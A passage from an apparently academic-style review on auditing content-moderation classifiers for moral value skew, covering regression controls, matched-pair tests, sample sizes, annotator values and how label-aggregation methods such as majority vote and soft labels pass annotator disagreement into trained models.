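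The controls should include the severity of any violation, the topic, the group the post is about, slurs, and tone. Topic is easy to underrate. *Grievance Politics vs. Policy Debates* (Wang, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2026) compared posts on Truth Social, Donald Trump's platform, with three conservative forums on Reddit. Toxicity was higher on Reddit, and on both platforms it was concentrated in cultural topics and talk about political leaders. An auditor who took authority posts mainly from arguments about leaders and care posts mainly from arguments about hospitals would measure the effect of topic as much as that of moral appeal.

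A regression can give wrong estimates if it omits a factor that affects moderators' decisions. Moderators may react to sarcasm, or to the message that a post answers. If authority posts are more often sarcastic replies and the data don't record this, the estimated effect of authority will include the effects of those factors. Jung and colleagues call this *omitted-variable bias* and consider it nearly unavoidable, since nobody can measure everything relevant to a decision.

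The opposite mistake is to control for too much. In 1955 the Duke Power Company began requiring a high-school diploma for promotion, which shut out most of its black employees. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971) the US Supreme Court held that the rule was unlawful, whatever the company had intended, because it had little to do with job performance. A regression of promotions on race that controlled for diplomas would have found less discrimination, or none, because the diploma rule was what kept most black employees from promotion. Jung and colleagues use the case to explain this mistake, which is called *included-variable bias*.

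In a moderation audit, tone is the control most likely to hide moral value skew. Wang and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective, an automatic scorer with known biases involving dialect and words for identity groups. They reasoned that its biases would cancel out in a comparison between platforms because the same scorer rated every post. This works if the biases are equally strong on both sides of the comparison. If a scorer rates demands for obedience as more toxic than equally blunt demands for compassion, controlling for its scores removes the skew the auditor is looking for.

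Measured skew can depend heavily on the choice of controls. *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2020) examined 84,068 comments under 258 political YouTube videos and counted a comment as moderated if it disappeared between January and June 2018. Comments under right-leaning videos disappeared more often. The researchers then used the control variables to estimate how likely each comment was to be under a left-leaning or a right-leaning video. When they compared comments with similar estimates, the difference was no longer significant.

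Some of these controls are easy to defend, such as swearing and whether fact-checkers had found misinformation in the video. It is harder to defend adjusting for words about government and foreign countries, which break no rule, or for the number of dislikes. Jiang and colleagues included dislikes because disliked videos attract more complaints and more attention from moderators. But if political opponents dislike and report right-leaning videos in large numbers and moderators respond, the adjustment would hide a form of political bias. The data also recorded the political leaning of the video, not the comment, so a left-wing insult under a right-wing video counted as right-leaning.

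Jung and colleagues propose *risk-adjusted regression* to avoid both mistakes. Adapted to moderation, the method would use everything known about a post to estimate the probability that it breaks the policy, and compare flag rates between moral appeals while controlling only for that probability. Tone would then affect the comparison only to the extent that it predicts violations. The last step would be to calculate how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be to explain the result. In an analysis of 2.2 million police stops in New York, the method showed that officers searched black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to carry a weapon. The gap was much larger than in a regression with every available control.

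One advantage of auditing moderation rather than policing is that people can read the posts the model did not flag, while police learn whether someone has a weapon only if they search. A more serious disadvantage is that nothing settles whether a post is "degrading" the way a search settles whether someone has a weapon.

### Matched pairs

Instead of adjusting for the differences between real posts, an auditor can write posts that differ only in their moral appeal. For the curfew dispute, one pair might be:

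- Authority: "Scrap the curfew. Parents make the rules for their children, and the council should respect that."
- Care: "Scrap the curfew. Children will hide from the police in the dark, and some will get hurt."

Both texts contain the same demand to the same council and are about the same length. If a model flags only one, the difference cannot be due to topic or political side.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, used this approach for words that name identity groups, swapping one for another and comparing the scores. One toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98 percent probability of being toxic, compared with 2 percent for "Some people are straight".

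Swapping the moral appeal in a text means changing more than one word, but political psychologists already write arguments that support the same position with different moral appeals. Stanford News' *New research shows how to make effective political arguments, Stanford sociologist says* (2015) describes experiments by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer in which conservatives read a case for same-sex marriage based on either equality or the patriotism of same-sex couples. In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) wrote two arguments for each of nine positions, one appealing to loyalty, authority or sanctity and the other to care or fairness. The two arguments in a pair differed in length by 9 percent on average.

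McNemar's test is the standard way to analyse yes-or-no verdicts on pairs. It ignores pairs in which the two versions got the same verdict and asks whether the rest lean to one side by more than chance would allow. Imagine 1,000 harmless pairs. The model flags both versions in 30 of them, only the authority version in 50, only the care version in 20, and neither in 900. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two lopsided counts divided by their sum:

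(50 − 20)² / (50 + 20) = 12.9

A test statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5 percent level. A model without skew would produce a result this lopsided in about one in 3,000 audits. The false-positive rates here are 8 and 5 percent. With two unrelated sets of 1,000 posts, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 150 audits. Comparing pairs is more sensitive because the posts in each pair match in topic and difficulty, which removes variation that would otherwise obscure skew.

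The method works only if both versions deserve the same verdict. Garg and colleagues note that a model should score "That's so gay" and "That's so straight" differently, because only the first uses a common insult. They call such pairs *asymmetric counterfactuals*, and they focused on harmless comments because these produce such pairs less often.

Moral appeals bring the same danger, as some of Jansson and Strimling's arguments show, although the researchers wrote them to persuade people, not to test moderators. Their fairness argument for universal healthcare is that everyone should have access to doctors and medicine. The sanctity version refers to purifying America of infectious diseases "spread by those who are uninsured". Both support the same position, but the second describes a group of people as a source of contamination, which many hate-speech policies forbid in some form. A model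 that flagged only that version might be applying its policy correctly. The pair on military spending is flawed in another way, because its care-and-fairness argument mentions freedom of speech and movement. Readers could well take this as an appeal to liberty, and the set has no arguments written to appeal to liberty.

Writing pairs by hand is slow, so an auditor may ask a language model to do the rewriting. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found that models told to change only one attribute of a text also change others, such as tone, length and grammar. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrected typing errors. Comparing an original with its rewrite then measures the effect of the corrections along with the effect of the attribute.

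Their remedy is to rewrite each post twice. Suppose the moderator model gives a care post a score of 0.10, its authority rewrite 0.22, and a second rewrite, back to care, 0.18. Comparing the original with the authority rewrite puts the effect of authority at 0.12. But the second rewrite appeals to care, as the original does, and still scores 0.08 higher, so 0.08 of the difference comes from the rewriting itself. Comparing the two rewrites puts the effect of authority at 0.04.

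Reber and colleagues developed the method for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, but it requires only a score. An auditor should apply it to the score, before a threshold converts the score to a yes-or-no verdict, because the correction assumes that side effects are additive, which isn't true of a verdict. The correction also assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions, so it would fail if the rewriter became sterner whenever it wrote about authority.

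Even perfect pairs can show only how the appeal affects the verdict. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier can give matching verdicts on pairs and still have unequal error rates on real comments, and that the reverse can happen too. Real posts are also needed to measure how many users a skew affects. If hardly anyone opposes curfews by appealing to parental authority, a skew on such posts affects few people.

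### How many posts an audit needs

Telling a false-positive rate of 5 percent from one of 8 percent takes about 1,060 harmless posts per concern. That gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap if it exists, with the usual 5 percent risk of finding one where there is none. The formula multiplies a constant for those two choices by the variability of the verdicts, and divides by the square of the gap:

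n = 7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,060

Violations don't count towards this number. In the example at the start of this section, an auditor would have to collect about 1,325 authority posts and 1,180 care posts to have enough harmless ones.

The number of posts needed grows quickly as the gap shrinks. Telling 5 percent from 6 takes about 8,200 harmless posts per concern, although a one-point gap would affect many people on a platform with millions of posts a day. Comparing all six concerns makes 15 comparisons, and guarding against a chance finding in any of them raises the number needed to detect a gap between 5 and 8 percent from 1,060 per concern to about 1,900. Errors in the moral labels usually shrink the gap, so they raise the number further. Matched pairs need fewer posts. If verdicts on the two versions agree as often as in the McNemar example, about 610 pairs are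 enough to detect the gap between 5 and 8 percent.

### Unequal rule-breaking

All these methods separate skew from differences in how often groups break the rules. The best-known evidence that the distinction matters comes from politics. *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh, 2024) summarises a study that Mosleh and four colleagues published in *Nature*. The study covered a sample of 9,000 Twitter users who had shared election hashtags in October 2020, half of them for Trump and half for Biden. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6 percent of the Trump group and 4.5 percent of the Biden group.

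The researchers argued that the unequal suspensions were not evidence for or against bias at Twitter, because the two groups had posted different things. The Trump group had shared four times as many links to low-quality news sites. The result held whether the sites were rated by eight professional fact-checkers or by groups of ordinary people balanced between left and right. A platform that enforced a neutral rule against misinformation would therefore have suspended more Trump supporters.

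*Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) addresses the objection that fact-checkers lean left by using data from Community Notes, the system on X (formerly Twitter) in which users attach corrections to posts. X publishes a note only if users who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. Republicans wrote 60 percent of the posts for which someone proposed a note and 70 percent of the posts whose notes received this cross-party approval. If the imbalance had come from partisan Democrats proposing notes, the approval step should have reduced it.

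This is good evidence about misinformation and political parties, but applying it to moral appeals requires an inference. The argument is also weaker for hate speech and harassment than for misinformation, because people with opposed politics can check a false claim about a vaccine against the same facts, but they have no such facts to settle whether a remark about immigrants is degrading.

One objection to this whole line of argument is that the rules, and the labels that say who broke them, may already favour some values. In *What Does Research Tell Us About Technology Platform "Censorship"?*, Macpherson (2025) reviewed eight years of research for the advocacy group Public Knowledge. Macpherson argues that platforms moderate conservatives more because conservatives break the rules more, but also finds that moderation falls unfairly on people of colour, LGBTQ+ people, religious minorities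 and women. The possible causes listed include the drafting of policies and bias in training data. If rules and training data can burden those groups, they could in principle also burden people who argue from authority or sanctity. Whether they do is an empirical question, and higher rates of rule-breaking cannot answer it, because the rules define what counts as breaking them. Macpherson notes that during the pandemic most platforms judged posts against sources such as the World Health Organization, so contradicting those sources became a violation.

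Biased rules and biased labels call for different tests. A platform might ban all posts that call sexual behaviour "impure" but allow posts that call the same behaviour "harmful". A model that enforced this policy accurately would have no moral value skew as defined here, because the two kinds of post do not break the policy equally. The unfairness would be in the policy, and the test would be whether the rule serves its stated purpose, as in *Griggs*.

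Biased labels, by contrast, can hide a real skew. In the first example, the model wrongly flagged 5 percent of harmless posts in both groups, and 200 authority posts were labeled as violations. Suppose 50 of those 200 were harmless, but annotators marked them as violations because they disliked the sentiment. The model flagged 90 percent of the posts labeled as violations, including 45 of these 50. Adding the 40 false positives already counted gives 85 wrong flags on 850 harmless authority posts, or 10 percent, twice the rate for care. An auditor who relied on the original labels would have reported equal error rates.

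Error rates can't reveal skew in the labels because they take the labels as correct, and a larger sample or more controls wouldn't change that. Matched pairs are less exposed to this problem, because the auditor only needs agreement that two versions of a post deserve the same verdict, not what that verdict should be. Without matched pairs, people whose moral concerns differ from those of the first annotators have to label the posts again.

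## How annotators' values shape their labels

Having other people relabel the posts is worthwhile only if their values lead them to different labels. Some studies test this by asking people how offensive or harmful a text is, and others ask whether a platform should remove it. Values affect both answers, but someone who sees more harm in a post does not always want it removed.

### Three judgments in one label

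An annotator might have to apply a forum's ban on "degrading remarks about groups of people" to this post from the curfew dispute: "Clean up the riverside. Decent families shouldn't have to walk past that filth." The annotator first has to notice a possible offence. Some will take "filth" to mean litter, and others will take it to mean the teenagers who meet there. Annotators who think it means the teenagers then have to judge how bad the remark is, since the policy does not ban every complaint about young people. They may also weigh the offence against the writer's freedom to complain about a public place, and let a nasty post stand.

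Whether annotators should weigh harm against free expression when labeling a post depends on their instructions. Annotators who apply a written policy should not, because the policy already sets how much speech to restrict. But if they are simply asked whether the post should come down, this weighing is most of the task.

Annotators sometimes judge by their own values even when given written categories. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to check 1,000 AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, and analysed 5,372 comments explaining the ratings. Many comments gave reasons outside those categories, including sanctity. People also rated the images as more harmful to others than to themselves, so a question that asks only about "harm" leaves annotators to decide whose harm counts. A third of the annotators wrote no comments, so the comments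 come mostly from the more talkative ones, and people may judge images differently from posts.

### Beliefs and toxicity ratings

The same belief can make a person lenient with one post and strict with another. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, found this among 641 Americans who rated the same 15 posts for offensiveness and racism and completed questionnaires about their beliefs. Five posts were racist towards Black people but contained no swearing. Five others, such as a complaint about mosquito bites, contained swearwords but insulted no group. The last five were in African American English, a set of dialects common among Black Americans, and were neither racist nor vulgar.

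The table gives the correlations between people's beliefs and how offensive they found the first two kinds of post. A dash means the correlation was not significant.

| Belief or leaning | Racist posts | Posts with swearwords |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | – |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | – |
| Support for free offensive speech | −0.39 | – |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | 0.17 |
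| Traditionalism | −0.21 | 0.25 |

Traditionalism here means respect for elders, obedience and established norms, so it is the closest thing in the study to the moral concern for authority. Traditionalists found the racist posts less offensive, and the swearing more offensive, than other people did. They would look strict as annotators in a dataset full of swearing and lenient in one full of racist remarks. No belief predicted how offensive people found the African American English posts.

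Squaring the correlations shows that racist beliefs account for about 26 percent of the variation between people in rating the racist posts, and traditionalism for about 4 percent. The first figure partly reflects people's reluctance to call their own views offensive, because the questionnaire measured resentment of minorities and denial of racial inequality, and some of the posts expressed much the same opinions ("Why can't I have white pride day?"). Both figures also describe a person's average over five posts, which smooths out much of the randomness in single ratings, so a single label depends less on beliefs than these figures suggest.

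In a second experiment, which was closer to ordinary annotation, 173 raters labelled 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black raters rated each post. People with racist beliefs again rated racist posts as less offensive (regression coefficient −0.13) and less racist (−0.19). Political leaning no longer predicted ratings of racist posts, but conservatives rated posts in African American English as more offensive (0.14) and more racist (0.21).

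Oddly, raters who more strongly supported free offensive speech also tended to rate these posts as more racist (0.22). If their support reflected a general tolerance of rough language, they should have rated the posts as less racist. Unlike the posts in the first experiment, some of these contained a slur that many Black speakers have reclaimed, and conservatives' ratings of racism rose most for those posts (0.47). Some raters may have reacted to the word without considering who was using it or how.

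Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with scores from Perspective, the automatic toxicity scorer. For racist posts, Perspective's scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low, a difference just short of statistical significance. For posts in African American English, Perspective's scores matched traditionalists' racism ratings better than other people's. One would expect this pattern if annotators' values carried over into the model, but the researchers called the comparison a pilot and did not trace the pattern to the people who labelled Perspective's training data.

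### Care and sanctity in 21 countries

The cross-cultural study by Davani and colleagues measured moral concerns directly. Participants from eight world regions rated 4,554 online comments on a five-point scale, and at least three people from each region rated each comment. The average rating was lowest in Oceania and in a group of East and Southeast Asian countries (0.80) and highest in Arab countries (1.19).

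To see whether moral concerns explained these differences, the researchers used *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of a difference between groups a third variable accounts for. For example, it can estimate how much of the gap between two regions exists because people in one score higher on care. Care and sanctity accounted for a significant part of the regional differences, but equality, proportionality, loyalty and authority did not. The average effects were tiny even for care (0.034 points) and sanctity (0.007 points).

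Moral concerns mattered more between people in the same country. Someone who scored one point above their country's average on care rated comments 0.14 points more offensive, and the figure for sanctity was 0.05. Two people from the same country who are two points apart on care would therefore differ by 0.28 points, about a fifth of the typical spread of ratings within a region (1.2 to 1.5 points around the average). Davani and colleagues reported this test only for care and sanctity. Authority and loyalty explain none of the differences between regions, but they could still affect how strict individual annotators are.

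Differences between individuals made up 39.5 percent of all the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. Care and sanctity can account for only a small part of that 39.5 percent. Some of the rest probably has little to do with values, since people who are equally offended may choose different ratings, such as "slightly offensive" and "moderately offensive".

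Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which covered profanity and strongly impolite or hurtful words meant to insult a person or group. The regional differences were a little smaller in this half but still significant. The definition left much to personal judgment, because annotators still had to decide what counts as strongly impolite.

In *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) analysed the same data in a different way, so their results are not independent confirmation. They sorted the annotators into six clusters with similar moral profiles and divided the agreement within each cluster by its agreement with everyone else. A ratio of 1 means that members agree as much with each other as with outsiders. One cluster had a ratio of 1.46, another had 0.75, and the other four were close to 1. When annotators were grouped by region instead, six of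 the eight regions had ratios significantly above 1. Agreement was low throughout, never above 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A platform that recruited annotators with similar moral profiles would therefore have little reason to expect matching labels.

Perspective's scores agreed slightly more with the ratings of annotators who scored high on care. This could mean that the model's scores reflect a care-centred idea of offensiveness. It could also be a side effect of strictness, since both Perspective and these annotators gave the comments fairly high scores.

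### Significant traits that explain little

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PLURIHARMS*, had 100 Americans rate the same 150 requests to an AI assistant, producing 15,000 ratings. Raters imagined that the assistant answered helpfully and accurately, and scored the possible harm from 0 to 100. The researchers chose mostly borderline requests, such as a question about which objects the academic literature most often links to self-harm.

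Ten of the 13 rater characteristics in the study's model were significant predictors of harm ratings. Liberals, men and more educated people gave lower ratings, while people who used social media often or had experienced more toxicity online gave higher ones. Together, the characteristics explained only 2.3 percent of the variation in ratings. Letting the effect of one characteristic, such as education, depend on the others raised this to 6.9 percent. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved crime or harm to children, explained 27.3 percent.

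Personal characteristics that explain only 2.3 percent of the variance in harm ratings can still change labels. That percentage corresponds to a correlation of 0.15 between the ratings predicted from people's characteristics and the ratings they give. If ratings follow a bell curve and the platform splits its raters into halves by predicted strictness, the stricter half will give above-average harm ratings about 55 percent of the time and the more lenient half about 45 percent. This difference hardly matters for a clearly dangerous request, but the choice of raters could decide the label for a borderline one.

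Li and colleagues merged the moral questionnaire's five scales with measures of empathy, life values and familiarity with AI into three broad factors, which they describe as only weakly interpretable. The study therefore has no separate estimate for care or authority. The factors still affected which harms people noticed. Raters who leaned towards power and authority, and away from universal concern for others, gave more weight to sexual content and less to harm to children.

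Raters have stable personal standards that questions about politics, education and values capture only in small part. When GPT-4.1 was given 100 of a person's ratings, its predictions for the other 50 requests were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when it was given the group's average ratings instead. When it was given a written summary of the person's apparent values, which the model had inferred from the same 100 ratings, the error was 23 points, so the summary lost much of the information in the ratings.

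### Seeing harm and wanting removal

The studies so far asked people how bad a text is. Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, analysed data in which people also said what should happen to the text. The data contain 501,540 judgments by 16,221 Americans on 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. For each comment, annotators rated its toxicity from 0 to 4 and then said that it should stay, that it should be removed, or that it "depends on the context". Only 15 percent of the judgments favoured removal outright.

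Chen and Lee compared people who had judged the same comment, so differences in what each group read cannot explain the results. They also adjusted for age, education, race and politics. The last column of the table compares people who gave a comment the same toxicity rating. "LGB" stands for lesbian, gay and bisexual.

| Group | Toxicity seen | Demand for removal | Demand at equal toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
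| Women, compared with men | Slightly lower | Higher | Higher |
| Asian people, compared with white people | Slightly lower | Higher | Higher |
| LGB people, compared with others | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| People with a graduate degree, compared with high school | Higher | About the same | Lower |
| Liberals, compared with conservatives | Lower | Lower | About the same |

Women rated comments as slightly less toxic than men did but wanted more of them removed. For comments on which people disagreed about removal, the predicted chance of choosing removal was 33 percent for women and 30 percent for men. The difference grew with the toxicity rating. Among people who called a comment "not at all toxic", women were no more likely than men to want it removed, but among those who called it "extremely toxic", women's odds of wanting it removed were about twice men's.

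People with graduate degrees showed almost the reverse pattern. They rated comments as more toxic than people who had only finished high school did, but at any given level of toxicity, their odds of demanding removal were more than a third lower. The two tendencies roughly cancelled out, so they would look strict in an annotation task about toxicity but not in one about removal.

Liberals had about 25 percent lower odds than conservatives of wanting a comment removed, but the gap disappeared among people who gave the same toxicity rating. Politics seems to have affected whether people noticed an offence and how severe they judged it to be, but not whether they thought a comment of a given severity should be removed.

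These results do not prove that women and men weigh free expression differently. Women may give a lower rating than men to a comment that bothers both equally, in which case a woman's "moderately toxic" would indicate a stronger reaction than a man's. The survey included no questions about people's reasons and did not measure their moral values.

Chen and Lee also simulated moderation teams with different shares of men. For each comment, one randomly chosen team member who had rated it decided whether it stayed. Moderation reduced the toxicity that women perceived in the comments by 22.5 percent when men made up 10 percent of the team, but by only 12 percent when they made up 90 percent. The method probably produces part of this effect, because each comment had only about five ratings and the simulated moderator had given one of them. If a woman rated a comment as toxic and wanted it removed,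 her rating raised the toxicity that women perceived in it, and her decision as moderator then removed it. Similar gaps appeared when several simulated moderators took a majority vote, although Chen and Lee had to estimate most of those votes with a model trained on the same ratings.

### Removing claims that everyone agrees are false

Survey experiments on misinformation isolate the third judgment better because researchers can tell every participant that a claim is false. In *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023) showed 1,120 American Democrats and Republicans false news headlines and told them that fact-checkers had established the headlines were false. Democrats wanted a headline removed in 69 percent of cases and Republicans in 34 percent. Democrats regarded removal as censorship in 29 percent of cases and Republicans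 in 65 percent.

Some people did not believe the fact-checkers and rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, so disagreement about facts could have caused part of the gap. But when Appel and colleagues looked only at people who agreed that the headline was inaccurate, Democrats were still nearly twice as likely to want it removed. The gap also remained for headlines that both parties considered about equally inaccurate.

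Party interest had a smaller effect, and only among Democrats, who wanted to remove 75 percent of the false headlines that favoured Republicans but 64 percent of those that favoured their own party. Republicans treated both kinds alike. Over 60 percent of the Democrats' leniency arose because they were more likely to believe headlines that favoured their party.

The experiment does not show that moral values cause the remaining gap. Appel and colleagues note that Republicans may put more weight on free speech, but may also have adopted the position of party leaders, who had spent years describing content removal as censorship. A preference adopted from party leaders could change quickly if those leaders changed their minds.

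Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, directly asked 2,564 Americans whether protecting free expression or preventing disinformation was more important to them if they absolutely had to choose. Forty-seven percent chose free expression, including 64 percent of Republicans and about a third of Democrats. Each person then judged 16 hypothetical cases in which the researchers randomly varied the topic, the consequences, and the account's history, political side and number of followers.

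People who put free expression first were no more likely to remove a post than to leave it up, whereas other respondents clearly favoured removal. The post's topic also affected decisions, with respondents removing 58 percent of posts denying climate change and 71 percent of those denying the Holocaust. Severe consequences, such as deaths, raised the chance of removal by 9 percentage points compared with no consequences, and a repeated offence raised it by 4 points.

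Holocaust denial was the only topic on which most Republicans, and most people who prioritized free expression, chose to remove posts. It was also the only topic on which the parties agreed about the facts. Differences in factual beliefs do not fully explain the party difference, because Republicans with accurate beliefs about a topic still removed fewer posts than Democrats with accurate beliefs.

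Kozyreva and colleagues found no clear sign that people were harsher on accounts from the other party, which seems to conflict with the Democrats' behaviour in the headline experiment. This could be because Kozyreva and colleagues varied who had posted a false claim, while Appel and colleagues varied which party the claim helped. A Democrat may not care who posts a false claim about vaccines but may still be more lenient towards a false claim that embarrasses Republicans.

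The link between free-speech values and removal also appears outside the United States. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries. Each person read a hateful message that called for the punishment of "those filthy animals". The messages differed only in whether they attacked a person over skin colour or ethnicity, gender, or sexual orientation. Overall, 72.4 percent wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account, 21.1 percent preferred a warning label or reduced visibility, and 6.9 percent would have done nothing.

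Support for removal or suspension was comparatively low in the United States and much higher in France, Brazil and South Africa. In every country, people who put protection from harm above free speech were more likely to support these measures. In most countries, people on the right were less likely to support them than people on the left. The target of the attack made little difference to the level of support.

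In both surveys, the question about values is very close to the question about removal. Someone who has just said that free speech matters more than preventing harm would look inconsistent if they then removed everything, although Theocharis and colleagues placed other questions in between to reduce the pressure to be consistent. Neither group of respondents was applying a written policy, and trained annotators who are not supposed to consider free expression may let it affect their labels less.

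### Why political differences change direction

Annotators on the left were stricter than those on the right in some of these studies and more lenient in others. Conservatives gave higher toxicity or harm ratings than liberals in the data of Chen and Lee and of Li and colleagues. In the first experiment by Sap and colleagues, conservatives were more lenient with racist posts and stricter with swearing. In the surveys on misinformation and on the hateful post, people on the right wanted less removed.

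Differences in content may explain some of this. If the comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan contained more crude language than racism, conservatives would rate them as more toxic overall, as Sap and colleagues found for swearing. Chen and Lee did not break down their results by type of comment, so this is a guess. The hateful message in the ten-country survey was more like the racist posts in the first experiment than like ordinary swearing, and conservatives were more lenient with both the message and those posts.

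Annotators' answers also depend on the question. Asking whether a company should remove a political falsehood raises the issue of who should control speech, which asking whether a comment is toxic does not. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because the people in Chen and Lee's data were also asked about removal, and the conservatives wanted more removed than the liberals did.

The effect of education is just as inconsistent. More educated people rated online comments as more toxic in Chen and Lee's data, but rated requests to an AI assistant as less harmful in the study by Li and colleagues. Perhaps they are more likely to assume that someone who asks a chatbot about black-market weapons is curious rather than dangerous. None of the studies gave the same people both kinds of text, so nobody yet knows how much of the disagreement comes from the texts and how much from the samples.

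Anyone hiring annotators should test candidates on the kinds of posts they will label and the exact question they will answer, because politics or education alone would be a poor guide to how strict they will be.

### From an annotator's values to a post's moral appeal

These findings all link a rater's values or background to the labels they give, but none shows that posts appealing to a particular value receive more violation labels, or that a model trained on the labels flags such posts more often.

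The effect of care on offensiveness ratings does not show whether the labels are skewed unless the results are broken down by the moral topic of the posts. Suppose annotators who score high on care wrongly label 12 percent of harmless posts as violations, and those who score low label 8 percent. If each group is equally strict with posts about authority and posts about care, replacing one group with the other changes how strict the labels are overall but creates no skew. Skew would arise if the high-care group wrongly labelled 16 percent of the harmless authority posts as violations but only 8 percent of the harmless care posts. Its average over equal numbers of both would still be 12 percent, the same as in the case without skew.

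Traditionalists reacted in opposite ways to racism and swearing, which shows that annotators' values can affect how they label some posts differently from others. But Sap and colleagues sorted their posts by racism, dialect and vulgarity, not by moral appeal. The message in the ten-country survey used the language of sanctity ("filthy animals"), but every respondent saw the same words, so the survey cannot show whether they would have judged a version in the language of care or loyalty less harshly.

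The D3CODE data come closest to allowing a direct test. About 500 of the comments were selected because a classifier detected moral language in them. Regions disagreed less about these comments than about comments that mention social groups such as Muslims or transgender people. The standard deviation of the regions' majority ratings was 0.31 for the moral comments and 0.47 for those mentioning social groups. This suggests that moral language alone is not what divides annotators most, but the evidence is weak because the two sets of comments also differ in many other ways.

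Davani and colleagues collected the moral comments partly so that others could study how content relates to disagreement. The data also include each annotator's moral scores, so researchers could check whether people who value authority are more lenient with comments that appeal to it. They could not do the same for liberty, because neither the questionnaire nor the classifier's training data covers it.

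## Combining labels: majority vote and pluralistic alternatives

Several annotators usually label the same post, but a classifier usually learns from a single label per post. Whoever prepares the training data therefore has to combine the answers, typically by *majority vote*, which keeps the answer most annotators chose. *Pluralistic labelling* instead collects and keeps the judgments of people with different values. The choice of method affects how much of the annotators' disagreement reaches the model.

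### How a vote can widen a difference

Suppose annotators in group A flag a certain post with probability 0.6 and those in group B with probability 0.2. If 70 percent of the annotator pool belongs to A, a random annotator flags the post with probability 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. If only 30 percent belongs to A, the probability is 0.32, which is 16 percentage points lower solely because the make-up of the pool changed.

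Now let five random annotators vote. The post counts as a violation if at least three of them flag it, which happens with probability

10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is the probability for one annotator. The result is 0.46 for the first pool and 0.19 for the second, so the 16-point gap has become 27 points.

If each of five annotators independently flags a harmless authority post with probability 0.48 and an equally harmless care post with probability 0.32, majority vote will label 46 percent of the authority posts and 19 percent of the care posts as violations. A model trained on these labels will learn a larger skew than the average annotator has.

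Majority voting can also narrow a gap. If the probabilities are 0.20 and 0.04, also 16 points apart, a majority vote of five annotators flags about 6 percent of the first kind and almost none of the second. With a very large number of voters, both kinds would be labeled "no violation" even if the probabilities were 0.48 and 0.32. Small panels widen differences when annotators are almost evenly split, which is also when their values are most likely to decide the label.

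More sophisticated voting can make things worse. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) reviews over 110 works on annotator disagreement, including models that estimate each annotator's reliability and then infer one true label. Skorski and Landowska used such a model to find moral appeals, a task where an annotator can miss something in the text. But when the question is how offensive a post is, the model can't distinguish annotators who regularly dissent because of different values from careless ones, so it gives both less weight.

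### Changing the people or the question

The simplest alternative is to recruit a more varied pool of annotators. For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) had 828 Americans rate 6,822 posts about eight groups, including Muslims, women and Black people. Each post had six annotators, three of whom belonged to the group it was about. They rated how toxic the post would be to that group from 1 to 5, and a score above 3 counted as toxic. Members and outsiders disagreed on 27.5 percent of the posts. Outsiders were more often the stricter ones, but they tended to miss harm in posts about Asian people.

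Suvarna and colleagues then trained a classifier on the members' labels, and it outperformed the best existing system by 5.5 percent in tests that also used the members' labels as the correct answers. The gain therefore shows that a model can learn a chosen group's judgments, but not that those judgments are right. The posts were also machine-written, and many came with an invented conversation around them.

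A platform with a varied pool of annotators still needs a way to combine their labels. If the platform in the first example recruits equally from A and B, a random annotator flags the post with probability 0.40, while a majority vote of five annotators flags it with probability 0.32. Someone also has to decide whether to recruit equal numbers or to match each group's share of the population or of the platform's users.

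Another option is to have annotators rate harm on a scale, say from 1 to 5, and train the model to predict the average rating. Training usually minimizes the squared difference between the predicted and actual ratings. The platform then decides how high a predicted rating must be to count as a violation, whereas with yes-or-no labels each annotator decides individually what counts.

Averaging also doesn't widen gaps between pools the way voting does. If group A rates a post 4 and group B rates it 3, a pool that is 70% group A averages 3.7 and a pool that is 30% group A averages 3.3, however many people take part. But a cut-off at 3.5 would turn that small gap into opposite verdicts. Scales also have a practical drawback. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which finer ratings varied more between people than yes-or-no labels did, and warn that poor working conditions make annotators less consistent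 with fine-grained schemes.

### Soft labels and per-annotator models

The remaining methods keep the individual votes and change what the model learns from them. The table shows this for a post that annotators 1 and 2 flagged and annotator 3 did not. The predicted probability of a flag is q, and q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the predictions for each annotator.

| Method | Input | Training target | Loss for this post | Output |
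|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Text | Flag | −log q | One score |
| Soft label | Text | ⅔ flag, ⅓ no flag | −⅔ log q − ⅓ log(1 − q) | One score, the expected share of flags |
| One head per annotator | Text | Flag, flag, no flag | −log q₁ − log q₂ − log(1 − q₃) | One score for each annotator |

With the majority label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a post that a third of its annotators would have left alone. The soft-label loss penalizes this overconfidence. It is smallest when q is two thirds, at 0.64, and rises to 1.03 when q is 0.95.

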